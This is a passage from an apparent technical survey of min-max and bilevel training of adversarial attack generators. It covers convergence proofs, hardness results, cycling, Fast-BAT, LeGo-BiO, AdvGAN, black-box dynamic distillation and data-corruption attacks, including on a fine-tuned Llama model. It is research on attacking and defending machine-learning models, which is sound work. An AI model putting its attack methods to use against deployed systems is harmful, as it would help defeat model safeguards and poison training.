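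| Optimiser | Smaller network | Smaller, averaged | Larger network | Larger, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous Adam | 6.05 | 5.85 | 7.51 | 7.68 |
| Alternating Adam | 5.45 | 5.72 | 7.57 | 8.01 |
| Adam with extragradient steps | 6.38 | 6.38 | 7.90 | 8.47 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 | 5.80 | 7.98 | 8.18 |

Extragradient steps beat both plain schedules on both networks, as the small game would suggest. Contrary to its other predictions, optimistic and alternating steps both did worse than simultaneous ones on the smaller network, although *Solving Neural Min-Max Games* (2025) cites empirical studies in which alternation often converges faster. The score measures image quality, not distance to an equilibrium, so an optimiser could improve it without settling.

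Averaging has the weakest theoretical support outside small games. The usual proofs rely on Jensen's inequality, by which a convex loss at the average of several points is no higher than the average of the losses at those points. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) points out that this argument fails without convexity, and Shugart and Altschuler call the averaged weights of GANs nonsensical as models. Their description seems too strong given the table, where averaging raised every score on the larger network. But averaging lowered one score on the smaller network, so an averaged generator needs to be tested like any other.

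The linear-classifier cycle depends on two conditions that may not hold for neural networks. First, the best attack shifts every input in a class the same way, so a retrained classifier can learn to predict the label from the shift itself. Against a neural network, the best perturbation usually differs from input to input. Second, the classifier trains to its optimum against each attack. Adversarial training of neural networks often takes one weight update per fresh attack, and alternation did no harm in the digit experiments under that schedule. Cycling is a greater risk when the generator updates rarely, because the target then takes many steps against the same attacks.

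The formula for the worst attack does not carry over, so the proven remedy does not either. Balcan and colleagues leave the case that lacks such a formula to future work.

Later results for neural networks are mixed. *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance* (2023) studies robust overfitting, in which a network's robustness to new attacks declines late in adversarial training. It attributes this to non-robust features that the network wrongly memorises after the learning rate drops, and notes the similarity to the linear result. It also cautions that the existing game theory of adversarial training covers only toy models and that the training dynamics of practical networks are hard to analyse. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) considers data built from separate robust and non-robust features. It proves that standard training of a network leads to a solution that relies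 on the non-robust features, while adversarial training converges to a robust one. The presence of non-robust features in the data is therefore not enough to make adversarial training fail.

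## What has been proved about convergence, and under which assumptions

Most convergence proofs for min-max and bilevel training assume little about the leader, whose loss may be as non-convex as a neural network's. They make strong assumptions about the follower, which must have a single best response that changes only slightly when the leader changes. These proofs can therefore cover an attack generator that is the leader against a simple model, but generally not one that is the follower.

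### Why the follower needs the faster learning rate

Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019), in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, analyse simultaneous updates for $\min_\theta\max_\xi L(\xi,\theta)$ with a separate learning rate for each player. They assume the gradient of $L$ is Lipschitz with constant $\ell$, so it cannot change abruptly, and that $\xi$ stays in a bounded convex set. Their main assumption is that $L$ is strongly concave in $\xi$, meaning it curves downward by at least some $\mu>0$ in every direction.

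The generator then has a unique best response $\xi^*(\theta)$, which moves at most $\kappa=\ell/\mu$ times as far as the model's weights do. Suppose the model's learning rate is of order $1/(\kappa^2\ell)$ and the generator's is of order $1/\ell$. Training then reaches a point where the gradient of the worst-case loss $\phi(\theta)=\max_\xi L(\xi,\theta)$ is no larger than a tolerance $\tau$, after on the order of $\kappa^2/\tau^2$ gradient evaluations. With noisy minibatch gradients, it takes on the order of $\kappa^3/\tau^4$.

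A game with one weight per player shows why the rates must differ. Let

$$L(\xi,\theta)=-\theta^2+2\theta\xi-\tfrac12\xi^2.$$

The generator's best response is $\xi=2\theta$, and substituting it gives $\phi(\theta)=\theta^2$, so the model should move to zero. The model's updates descend the gradient $-2\theta+2\xi$. This equals $2\theta$ when the generator is at its best response, so the updates take the model to zero. But if the generator is still at zero, the gradient is $-2\theta$, and the updates move the model away from zero.

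The area argument that Shugart and Altschuler applied to the game $xy$ shows how much faster than the model the generator must learn. In an alternating round, the model's step multiplies areas in the $(\theta,\xi)$ plane by $1+2\eta_\theta$, and the generator's step multiplies them by $1-\eta_\xi$. With equal rates $\eta<\tfrac12$, the product $(1+2\eta)(1-\eta)$ is above 1, so the run cannot converge from every starting point. If the generator's rate is four times the model's, the product is below 1, and the run converges for every $\eta_\theta$ below $1/3$. For small rates, the product equals 1 when the ratio is about 2. Here $\kappa^2$ is about 13, so the theorem requires a larger ratio than this game needs.

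The general proof tracks the distance between the generator and its best response. Each generator step shrinks that distance by a constant factor, and each model step adds to it in proportion to how far the model moves. If the model moves slowly, the total error stays small enough for $\phi$ to fall.

The guarantee covers some point along the run, not necessarily the last one, and Lin and colleagues return a point drawn at random from the run. It also applies only to $\theta$, so the generator may still be changing a lot when the model is nearly stationary. This is acceptable to a defender who will discard the generator, but not to an attacker who wants to keep it.

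The experiments trained image classifiers against perturbations with a penalty on their squared size. A large enough penalty makes the attack problem strongly concave. Taking one attack step per model step, with the attack's learning rate 20 times the model's, gave better test accuracy for the time spent than using equal rates and 20 attack steps per model step. However, the perturbations were optimized separately for each image rather than produced by a generator.

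### Why a generator's weights fail the assumption

Swapping two hidden units in a generator, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves its output unchanged. If the two units differ, swapping them in an optimal generator gives different weights that are also optimal. A strongly concave function has only one maximiser, so the assumption of strong concavity in the generator's weights fails.

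Adding a penalty on the generator's weights does not help much. A strong enough penalty on their squared size makes the objective strongly concave over a bounded region, as the theorem requires. But the unique maximiser must then stay the same when any two hidden units in a layer are swapped, so all the units in that layer must be identical, and the layer is equivalent to a single unit.

Lin and colleagues also prove a result for objectives that are concave but not strongly concave. The best response can then jump even when the model barely changes, and the bound on gradient evaluations grows to order $1/\tau^6$. Halving the tolerance multiplies that bound by 64, compared with 4 in the strongly concave case. The required ratio between the learning rates also grows in proportion to $1/\tau^4$. *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization* (Lin, Jin and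 Jordan, 2024) extends the analysis to some non-smooth objectives but still assumes concavity.

A generator does not satisfy plain concavity either. If two copies of it differ only by swapped hidden units, concavity would require their average to attack at least as well as each copy. But averaging gives the swapped units the same weights, which usually weakens the network. The 2019 paper lists adversarial training of neural networks as a typical nonconvex-concave problem. That classification seems wrong without an added penalty, because a network's loss is not generally concave even in the perturbation of a single image.

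The theorem does apply, with signs reversed, when the generator leads and the model is simple. For example, logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights has a strongly convex training loss. The generator's objective can be non-convex, provided the generator has smooth activations and all the weights stay bounded. The classifier is the follower, so it needs the faster rate. The problem being solved is $\max_\xi\min_\theta L$, where the attacker commits first, so the solution does not give the defender a model that is robust to later attacks.

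### An ensemble attack with a proven rate

Another way to obtain an easy follower is to let it choose only the weights on a short list of fixed models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*, look for one perturbation $\delta$ of an image that fools $K$ classifiers at once. Let $F_i(\delta)$ be a loss that is low when classifier $i$ is wrong. Minimising the plain average of these losses tends to neglect the classifiers that are hardest to fool. They instead solve

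$$\min_{\delta\in\mathcal X}\;\max_{w\in\mathcal P}\;\sum_{i=1}^K w_iF_i(\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\Big\|w-\frac{\mathbf 1}{K}\Big\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of allowed perturbations and $\mathcal P$ contains all non-negative weights that sum to 1. The second player puts weight on whichever classifiers still resist. A small $\gamma$ lets it concentrate on the hardest classifier, and a large one holds the weights near equality.

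Alternating projected gradient descent-ascent takes one gradient step on $\delta$ and projects it back onto $\mathcal X$, then takes one step on $w$ using the new $\delta$ and projects that back onto $\mathcal P$. If every $F_i$ has a Lipschitz gradient, $\mathcal X$ is convex and compact, and the learning rates are small enough, the method converges to a stationary point at a rate of $O(1/T)$ in the number of iterations $T$.

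The objective is linear in $w$ apart from the quadratic penalty, so it is strongly concave in $w$ however complicated the classifiers are. The best response is the projection of $\mathbf 1/K+F(\delta)/\gamma$ onto $\mathcal P$. If a second network replaced $w$, there would be no such formula, and the swapping argument shows that the penalty, which works well for four mixture weights, would severely limit the network.

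The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack fooled all four classifiers when each pixel could change by at most 0.2 for MNIST and 0.05 for CIFAR-10.

| Weights on the four classifiers | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.2 | 73.3 |
| Fixed at the average of the learned weights | 77.8 | 81.0 |
| Learned during the attack | 90.2 | 84.4 |

On MNIST, most of the gain came from giving more weight to the two harder classifiers. Learning the weights during the attack added another 12 points, perhaps because the weights can adapt to each image. The theorem does not strictly cover all the experiments, because ReLU networks do not have Lipschitz gradients and one version of the attack limits the number of changed pixels, which makes $\mathcal X$ non-convex. The attack also improved in that version, from 84.0% to 92.0% on MNIST.

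The theorem does not require the losses to be convex in $\delta$, so one could replace $\delta$ with a smooth generator's weights, restricted to a bounded convex set, and keep the same rate. The proof would no longer apply if the classifiers were also retrained, because the second player would then control their weights.

### Local minimax points

Without concavity, an algorithm needs a weaker goal than finding a global solution. Even a local Nash equilibrium is a poor choice. In the game $-\theta^2+2\theta\xi-\tfrac12\xi^2$, $\phi$ has its minimum at $\theta=0$, but $(0,0)$ is not an equilibrium because changing the model's $\theta$ while holding the generator's $\xi$ fixed lowers the loss.

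*What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019) introduces the local minimax point, which takes the order of moves into account. At such a point $(\theta^*,\xi^*)$, $\xi^*$ is a local maximum of $L(\xi,\theta^*)$. In addition, for every sufficiently small radius $\rho$, $\theta^*$ must be a local minimum of

$$g_\rho(\theta)=\max_{\|\xi-\xi^*\|\le\rho}L(\xi,\theta).$$

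The generator may respond to the model, but only by a small amount. In the example, the generator can reach its best response $2\theta$ whenever $|\theta|\le\rho/2$, so $g_\rho(\theta)=\theta^2$ near zero and the origin qualifies.

*Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that local saddle points, where neither player gains from a small move alone, are a special kind of local minimax point. It also studies how local minimax points relate to the points where gradient descent-ascent is stable when the generator's Hessian is invertible. That condition matters because the origin in the game $xy$ is a local minimax point, but the maximising player's Hessian is zero there and plain alternating steps do not converge at any ratio of learning rates. Large generators tend to have nearly singular Hessians, since many changes to their weights barely affect the output. A local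 maximum over a generator's weights may also be a weak attack, so finding a local minimax point would not show that the model was robust.

### Finding a stationary pair is computationally hard

An even weaker target is a pair at which neither player can gain more than $\tau$ to first order by moving alone. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) proves that finding such a pair is PPAD-hard when each weight can range independently over $[0,1]$ and the objective is smooth. PPAD is a class of search problems, including computing a Nash equilibrium, in which a solution always exists but no known algorithm finds one efficiently in general. Unless every problem in PPAD has an efficient algorithm, no method can find these pairs in time polynomial in the problem size and $1/\tau$.

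Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis had already proved hardness in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (2020), but only for coupled constraints, where one player's move changes which moves the other can make. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* (2024) extended this to bilinear objectives when the two players face different constraints. Attack training does not normally have coupled constraints, because limits on the generator's weights do not depend on the classifier's weights. The 2026 result proves hardness without coupling, so it covers this case too.

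The earlier proofs used the joint constraint to keep the two players' variables nearly equal. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead build an objective that encodes two hard problems. A stationary pair solves the first, which is about assigning values in a circuit, if the variables are far enough apart where the construction requires it, and solves the second if they are too close together.

Finding a stationary point of a single network's loss is much easier, because each small gradient step lowers the loss and the loss cannot fall for ever. In min-max training, no comparable quantity improves with both players' steps. Under the usual assumptions about complexity, the theorem rules out an update schedule that works efficiently for every smooth objective. But it concerns worst cases, including objectives built to encode circuits, so a particular generator and classifier may still be easy to train.

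### Runs that settle on a cycle

The remedies that worked in the game $xy$ can also fail after a tiny change to it. In *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) prove that if learning rates shrink towards zero, simultaneous, alternating, extragradient and optimistic updates all eventually follow the path that infinitely small simultaneous steps would trace. This includes alternating schedules in which one player takes several steps for each step of the other. Extragradient's inward correction is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so it becomes negligible compared with the step as the rate shrinks.

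Their first example adds a small term to the bilinear game:

$$L=\theta\xi+c\big(\tfrac12\xi^2-\tfrac14\xi^4\big).$$

With infinitely small steps, half the squared distance from the origin changes at the rate $c(\xi^2-\xi^4)$. For small $c$ the path is nearly a circle of radius $r$, and over one lap $\xi^2$ averages $r^2/2$ and $\xi^4$ averages $3r^4/8$. The two averages are equal when $r^2=4/3$. Runs inside that circle drift outward and runs outside it drift inward, so they all end up near a cycle that passes through no stationary point. The game's only stationary point is the origin, which is not a solution because the generator is at a local minimum of the objective it is trained to maximise.

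The second example has a stationary point near $(\theta,\xi)=(0.08,0.41)$ that attracts nearby runs. An unstable cycle surrounds it and repels runs that approach from outside, so most end on another cycle farther out. The point is not local minimax, although Hsieh and colleagues call it desirable. The second derivative in $\xi$ there is about $+0.37$, so the generator is again at a local minimum of the loss. The point is stable at equal learning rates because the second derivative in $\theta$ is larger, about $+0.46$. It becomes unstable once the generator's rate is more than about 1.24 times the model's. The example shows that runs can end on a cycle, but it does not show that they miss a real solution.

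Averaging does not solve the problem, because the averages in these games settle at points where the gradient is not zero. The Adam optimiser also failed on both games. The paper acknowledges that whether such cycles occur in large-scale training is an open question. Both games have only two variables, and a flat loss curve from a real run could have many causes other than cycling.

### Bilevel problems with a strongly convex follower

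When the generator corrupts training data, the follower is the victim's whole training run. With $A$ the attacker's objective and $B$ the victim's training loss, the standard theory assumes that $B$ is strongly convex in $\theta$. The victim then has unique final weights $\theta^*(\xi)$, and the Hessian in the response gradient is invertible. A small training gradient also proves that the victim is near its optimum, because

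$$\|\theta-\theta^*(\xi)\|\le\frac{1}{\mu}\|\nabla_\theta B(\xi,\theta)\|.$$

Ghadimi and Wang, in *Approximation Methods for Bilevel Programming* (2018), compute the outer gradient at an approximate solution of the inner problem, since the exact solution is rarely available. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu, in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026), cite that work for an $O(1/T)$ rate on the squared norm of the outer gradient without sampling noise. With noise, the best standard methods reach $O(1/\sqrt T)$. A regularised linear victim can meet the assumptions, but a neural network victim does not, for the same reason that a generator's objective is not strongly concave.

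### When the victim has many solutions

Suppose a victim model predicts a label $y=\pm1$ as $\theta_1x_1+\theta_2x_2$. In clean data, $x_1$ equals the label and $x_2$ is an unrelated random sign. The attacker overwrites $x_2$ with a copy of $x_1$ in the training set. The squared training loss becomes $\tfrac12(1-\theta_1-\theta_2)^2$, which is zero on the line $\theta_1+\theta_2=1$. But the loss on clean data along this line is $\theta_2^2$, which can take any nonnegative value.

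The attacker's score therefore depends on which solution the victim picks. Writing $S(\xi)$ for the set of solutions, the optimistic and pessimistic versions of the attacker's problem are

$$\max_\xi\max_{\theta\in S(\xi)}A(\xi,\theta)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\xi\min_{\theta\in S(\xi)}A(\xi,\theta).$$

In the example, the optimistic value of this corruption is unbounded and the pessimistic value is zero. Neither value predicts the result of training. Gradient descent from zero weights ends at $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, with a clean loss of $\tfrac14$. From other starting weights $(a,b)$, it ends with $\theta_2=(1+b-a)/2$, so the final damage depends on the difference between the starting weights.

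The Hessian is singular because the training loss is flat along the line. Adding a small penalty on the squared weights makes the solution unique and puts it close to $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. Practitioners add a multiple of the identity to the Hessian, which also makes the response formula computable. But if the victim trains without the penalty, the formula gives the response of a different victim.

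### Fast-BAT

Zhang and colleagues made the follower's problem strongly convex by changing the attack. In their adversarial training method, Fast-BAT, the model leads and the attack on each image follows. They replace the attacker's loss with its linear approximation at a starting perturbation $z$ and add the penalty $\tfrac\lambda2\|\delta-z\|^2$. If the attacker minimises a loss $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$, the solution is one gradient step, clipped to the allowed range:

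$$\delta^*(\theta)=\mathrm{clip}\Big(z-\frac1\lambda\nabla_\delta\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}(\theta,z)\Big).$$

This attack's response to a change in the model is also easy to compute. A pixel at the limit stays there when the model changes slightly, so its response is zero. For any other pixel, the response is $-1/\lambda$ times the mixed derivative of $\ell_{\mathrm{atk}}$ with respect to that pixel and the model's weights. The formula ignores the curvature of the loss with respect to the input. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that ReLU networks are nearly piecewise linear. The older method Fast-AT uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The sign has zero derivative almost everywhere, so Fast-AT has no response term.

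The stated rate of convergence to a stationary point, or a small neighbourhood of one, is $O(1/\sqrt T)$ under assumptions about the bias of the gradients. The guarantee covers the linearised attack, not the strongest attack in the allowed range. The closed form also requires the follower to choose pixel values within simple limits, so it does not apply to a generator's weights.

### LeGo-BiO

Qiu and colleagues drop the requirement that the leader have access to the follower's objective. Their method, LeGo-BiO, changes one of the leader's variables, calls the follower again and divides the change in the follower's response by the change in the variable. This estimates one column of the response derivative. The leader combines this estimate with gradients of its own objective, which it can still compute.

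The proof replaces strong convexity with a weaker assumption, that the size of the gradient bounds the distance to the solution. Some non-convex problems also satisfy this assumption, but the follower's solution must still be unique and differentiable. If the follower's error shrinks geometrically during the run, the method converges at the standard rates, $O(1/T)$ without noise and $O(1/\sqrt T)$ with it, where $T$ is the number of iterations. If the error stays at a constant $e$, the squared gradient norm remains of order $d\,e^2$, where $d$ is the number of variables the leader controls.

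They also sketch an extension to many solutions, which requires the solution set to have a bounded diameter and the follower to choose smoothly among its members. The two-weight example fails the first requirement because its solutions form an infinite line. ReLU networks trained without a weight penalty fail it too, because multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

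The results below are for the same type of classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues ran the experiments at $\epsilon=16/255$, and Qiu and colleagues ran those at $10/255$. Fast-AT-GA adds a penalty that keeps gradients similar at nearby inputs. Each cell gives the percent accuracy on clean images, then under a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts.

| Method | $\epsilon=16/255$ | $\epsilon=10/255$ |
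|---|---|---|
| Fast-AT | 44.2 / 21.8 | 73.3 / 32.6 |
| Fast-AT-GA | 58.3 / 26.0 | 71.4 / 36.4 |
| Fast-BAT | 68.2 / 27.7 | 76.0 / 39.8 |
| LeGo-BiO | not tested | 77.2 / 39.1 |

At the larger $\epsilon$, Fast-BAT's clean accuracy also varied much less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.25 points compared with 7.27 for Fast-AT. But ordinary adversarial training with two PGD steps reached 68.0% clean accuracy and 24.3% accuracy under attack, so a response term isn't needed for much of the improvement in clean accuracy over Fast-AT.

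The LeGo-BiO result is harder to connect to its theory. One full update calls the follower $d+1$ times, and this classifier has about 11.2 million weights. Qiu and colleagues recommend the full method when the leader has a moderate number of variables. For large networks, they suggest sampling a few coordinates at a time, but they leave the convergence analysis of that version to future work.

The language-model experiment fits the method better. The leader chose weights for two groups of training data, and the follower fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so a full update needed only three fine-tuning runs. An attacker choosing the proportions of a few kinds of corrupted data would have a problem of similar size. With a generator of a million weights, the same procedure would require retraining the victim a million times for each update.

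## An attack network against a fixed image classifier and against one that retrains

Training an attack generator can involve alternating updates even when the target model never changes. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, an early generator for image attacks. AdvGAN attacks a fixed classifier, but its generator trains alongside a discriminator that learns to distinguish attacked images from clean ones.

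### AdvGAN's three losses

AdvGAN's generator $g_\xi$ tries to move every image into a chosen wrong class $t$. Write $D$ for the discriminator, whose output is the probability that an image is clean. The three losses are

$$\begin{aligned}
L_{\mathrm{adv}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x+g_\xi(x)),t)\big],\\
L_{\mathrm{GAN}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x+g_\xi(x)))\big],\\
L_{\mathrm{hinge}}&=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\|g_\xi(x)\|_2-c)\big].
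\end{aligned}$$

The generator minimises $L_{\mathrm{adv}}+w_1L_{\mathrm{GAN}}+w_2L_{\mathrm{hinge}}$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are fixed weights, and the discriminator maximises the same sum. The hinge loss is zero until the length of the perturbation exceeds $c$. Xiao and colleagues define $\ell$ as the highest score among the other classes minus the score of class $t$, with negative values set to zero. Once the classifier assigns an image to class $t$, this loss has no gradient, and further training on that image only makes the perturbation smaller or harder to detect.

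Without the discriminator, this would be a single-level problem. Each generator update changes the discriminator's training data, and each discriminator update changes the generator's loss, so training can cycle, as in any GAN. A generator that outputs no perturbation would defeat the discriminator completely but fail as an attack, so $w_1$ balances the two goals. To keep training stable, Xiao and colleagues replaced the logarithms with a least-squares loss that had worked better in earlier GANs.

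The discriminator also seems to help the attack. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with pixel changes of at most 0.3, the full objective gave an attack success rate of 98.3%. Without the discriminator the rate was 91.1%, and replacing the hinge with an ordinary penalty on the perturbation's length lowered it to 86.2%. The discriminator's benefit is odd, because at the best possible weights an extra term cannot reduce the sum of the other two. The discriminator may make the generator easier to train, or it may shift the balance between attack strength and perturbation size.

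A trained AdvGAN can outperform a separate search on each image. Against a public, adversarially trained MNIST classifier, it cut accuracy to 88.9%, compared with 93.7% for PGD. Excluding training time, it produced 1,000 attacks in under 0.01 seconds, while another optimisation method took more than three hours.

### Where a fixed-target generator falls short

Baronov and colleagues prove, under assumptions about the loss and the network, that two errors control the gap between GENADA's generator and the best attack. One arises if the network cannot represent the best attack, and the other if training does not find the best weights.

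In *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack*, Haldar and Song (2023) show that, under smoothness conditions, a large enough ReLU network can match the ideal attack on a fixed model as closely as desired, except on a small set of inputs near the points where the ideal attack is discontinuous. Their error bound shrinks as $W^{-\omega/d}$, where $W$ is the size of the network, $\omega$ measures how smooth the ideal attack is and $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the data. With $\omega=1$ and $d=10$, halving the bound would take a network about 1,000 times larger, so the theorem gives little assurance that a network of practical size can approximate the ideal attack well on complex images.

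Training can fail even when the generator is large enough. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) trained a generator against a fixed VGG19 classifier, using example images to specify the target class. When the total loss updated the whole generator, the encoder did not learn to extract features from those examples. The paper solved this by letting one part of the loss update the whole generator and another part update only the later layers. Because the classifier was fixed, cycling between it and the generator cannot have caused the failure.

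*AT-GAN* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) avoids alternation during the attack stage. It first trains an ordinary GAN to draw realistic images from random noise and a class label, then copies the GAN's generator and trains the copy against a fixed classifier. The loss has one term for fooling the classifier and another for staying close to the image that the original generator makes from the same noise. The original generator is frozen and this stage has no discriminator, so the problem is single-level.

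On MNIST classifiers adversarially trained with an iterative attack, AT-GAN succeeded in 90% to 99.7% of attempts and PGD in 6% to 81%. These rates are not directly comparable, because AT-GAN creates new images instead of making bounded changes to existing ones, and the classifiers had trained only on bounded changes. An AT-GAN image also counts as a success only if it still belongs to its intended class, and some published examples look unrealistic.

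### Dynamic distillation

AdvGAN needs the classifier's gradients during training. An attacker who can only query a black-box classifier $b$ can train a surrogate $s$ on the outputs of $b$, a process called distillation, and then train the generator against $s$. Static distillation minimises $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CE}(s(x),b(x))]$ over clean images $x$, where $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy, and then freezes $s$. The surrogate may match the black box on clean images but differ from it on the attacked images the generator produces.

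Dynamic distillation repeats two steps:

1. Hold the surrogate fixed, and train the generator and discriminator against it, starting from their previous weights.
2. Hold the generator fixed, query the black box on its attacked images, and train the surrogate to match the answers on both clean and attacked images:

$$\min_s\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(s(x),b(x))\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{CE}(s(x+g_\xi(x)),b(x+g_\xi(x)))\big].$$

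The generator therefore alternates with two networks, the discriminator and the surrogate, although the model it is meant to defeat never moves. Xiao and colleagues report these attack success rates in percent:

| Black-box classifier | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7 | 93.4 |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6 | 90.1 |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3 | 94.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 10.3 | 78.5 |
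| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 13.3 | 81.8 |

Dynamic distillation added only 7 points on model C, which had the same architecture as the surrogate. Xiao and colleagues describe the static results as 30% and 10%, the lowest figures for the two datasets. The static surrogate was also trained on fewer of the black box's outputs, so some of the gain may come from the extra queries rather than from alternation. A surrogate trained on the same number of randomly perturbed images would have been a useful comparison.

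This alternation should converge more easily than a game between an attacker and a defender, because the surrogate is trained to copy the black box, not to resist the attack. If it matched the black box on clean images and on everything the generator could produce, its loss would be at a minimum whatever the generator did. The surrogate would then stop changing, and the generator would be training against a fixed target.

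Training is still not guaranteed to reach that point. In each round the surrogate trains on clean images and the latest attacks, so it can lose accuracy on earlier attacks, and the generator may return to those. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) addresses a similar problem in attacks that copy a model without access to its training data. In that setting, the generator generates queries on which several substitute models disagree, and large changes in the queries between rounds make the substitutes harder to train. The method keeps one set of generator weights across rounds and adapts a copy of it to the current substitutes. It then updates the original weights, using the difference between the adapted and original weights as the gradient.

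*NODE-AdvGAN* (2024) argues that dynamic distillation has limited transfer to other models and that AdvGAN's perturbations are often too large. These criticisms come from a paper that proposes a competing generator, but the transfer problem is plausible because the surrogate learns to imitate a single black box.

### What happens when the classifier retrains

Xiao and colleagues also tested how well AdvGAN's attacks still work when the classifier changes. They trained the generator against an undefended model, then used its attacks on adversarially trained versions of the same architecture, which had never trained on AdvGAN's attacks. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 99.3% against the undefended model and between 14% and 21% against the defended ones. On MNIST, the rates against defended models were between 6% and 19%. These rates were higher than those of older attacks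 in all but one comparison, but they also show how much less effective a fixed generator can become when the classifier changes.

In *Machine vs Machine*, Hamm and Mehra (2017) first used a single-step gradient attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), on MNIST. In each round, they computed a new attack on the current classifier and then retrained the classifier on an equal mixture of clean and attacked images. They scaled pixel values to between $-1$ and 1, so their bound of $\epsilon=0.2$ is a tenth of the full range.

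At that bound, the undefended classifier had an error of 93.3% under attack. One round of retraining cut the error on the same attack to 1.1%, but a new attack raised it to 81.6%. Retraining on the new attack cut the error on that attack to 1.0%, but the error on the original attack rose back to 90.4%. This resembles the linear classifier that jumped between two sets of weights, each suited to the last attack. The classifier improved over a longer run, and after 80 rounds its error was 8.7% and 5.3% on the first two attacks and 13.1% on a new one.

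The same 80 rounds were much less successful at $\epsilon=0.4$. The final classifier had an error of 3.1% on a new attack and 68.8% on the first round's attack, so testing it only against the latest attack would have made it look robust.

### Hamm and Mehra's minimax algorithm

Hamm and Mehra then replaced FGSM with a generator, which they call an attack network. It has three fully connected layers of 300 units and receives both the image and its label. The classifier leads, and they approximate its response gradient by unrolling one generator step of size $\beta$. The classifier's gradient is then

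$$\nabla_\theta L+\beta\,\nabla^2_{\theta\xi}L\,\nabla_\xi L=\nabla_\theta\Big(L+\frac\beta2\|\nabla_\xi L\|^2\Big).$$

The response term therefore becomes a penalty on the generator's gradient, which automatic differentiation can handle. It discourages classifier weights at which a small change to the generator would raise the loss sharply. Fast-BAT later used a response term too, but for perturbations computed separately for each image. The full algorithm, with a general penalty weight $\gamma$, is:

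```
repeat:
    u = grad_theta ( L(xi, theta) + gamma/2 * ||grad_xi L(xi, theta)||^2 )
    v = grad_xi L(xi, theta)
    theta = theta - alpha*u;   xi = xi + beta*v
```

If the generator is at an interior maximum, its gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect, in line with Danskin's theorem. The penalty matters when the generator lags behind the classifier.

The game $L=-\theta^2+2\theta\xi-\tfrac12\xi^2$, in which the ordinary gradient can lead the classifier away from the solution, shows what the penalty can do. Since $\nabla_\xi L=2\theta-\xi$, the penalised gradient is

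$$-2\theta+2\xi+2\gamma(2\theta-\xi).$$

With $\gamma=1$ this equals $2\theta$, the gradient of the worst-case loss $\theta^2$, whatever the generator's parameters are. The match is exact only because the curvature in $\xi$ has size 1, so one-step unrolling causes no error by ignoring it.

The size of the penalty also matters in the game $L=\theta\xi$, where the classifier's penalised gradient is $\xi+\gamma\theta$. With $\gamma=\beta$, the value from the one-step derivation, this gradient equals the generator's new weight, $\xi+\beta\theta$. The algorithm then matches plain alternating updates in which the generator moves first, so it orbits the solution. A larger penalty moves the weights toward the solution. With both learning rates at 0.1 and $\gamma=1$, the distance from the solution eventually shrinks by almost 5% per step. Hamm and Mehra used $\gamma=1$ in their experiments, far above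 their listed generator learning rate of 0.001. The two numbers are not directly comparable because the Adam optimiser rescales gradients, but the penalty is better treated as a tuning parameter than as an exact one-step response.

### Why plain updates reach a different classifier

For comparison, Hamm and Mehra trained the same two networks by plain gradient descent-ascent. They attribute the difference in results to the type of solution each method searches for. Plain updates treat the players symmetrically and search for a local saddle point. The penalised method accounts for the generator's response, so it can converge to a min-max solution that is not a saddle point, such as the origin in the quadratic game. Plain updates with equal small learning rates move away from the origin, while penalised updates with $\gamma=1$ converge to it.

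Haldar and Song overlook this distinction. They replace the min-max problem with a search for a Nash equilibrium, because they say the two coincide in any zero-sum game, and train an attack network and a model in turn until they reach one. But the two coincide only if an equilibrium exists, and the quadratic game has none. Haldar and Song prove that the adversarial loss converges at a known rate as the amount of training data grows. Their theorem assumes that each player's problem has already been solved almost perfectly, so it does not show that alternating updates will solve it.

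Saddle points are a less certain explanation for Hamm and Mehra's experimental results. In the quadratic game, plain updates also reach the min-max solution if the generator's learning rate is high enough. The penalty changes the classifier's objective whenever the generator's gradient is not zero, so it could also help as an ordinary regulariser. The test errors levelled off at different values during training, and Hamm and Mehra infer from this that the solutions differ. They do not check whether either endpoint is a saddle point or a min-max solution.

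The finished classifiers are easier to compare. The table gives each one's percent error on MNIST, first against an attack network trained on it and then against a new FGSM attack.

| How the classifier was trained | $\epsilon=0.1$ | $\epsilon=0.2$ | $\epsilon=0.3$ | $\epsilon=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack network, with penalty | 1.0 / 5.8 | 1.0 / 10.9 | 1.8 / 11.6 | 36.4 / 7.9 |
| Attack network, plain updates | 1.0 / 4.8 | 1.6 / 9.6 | 3.2 / 15.8 | 89.7 / 33.4 |
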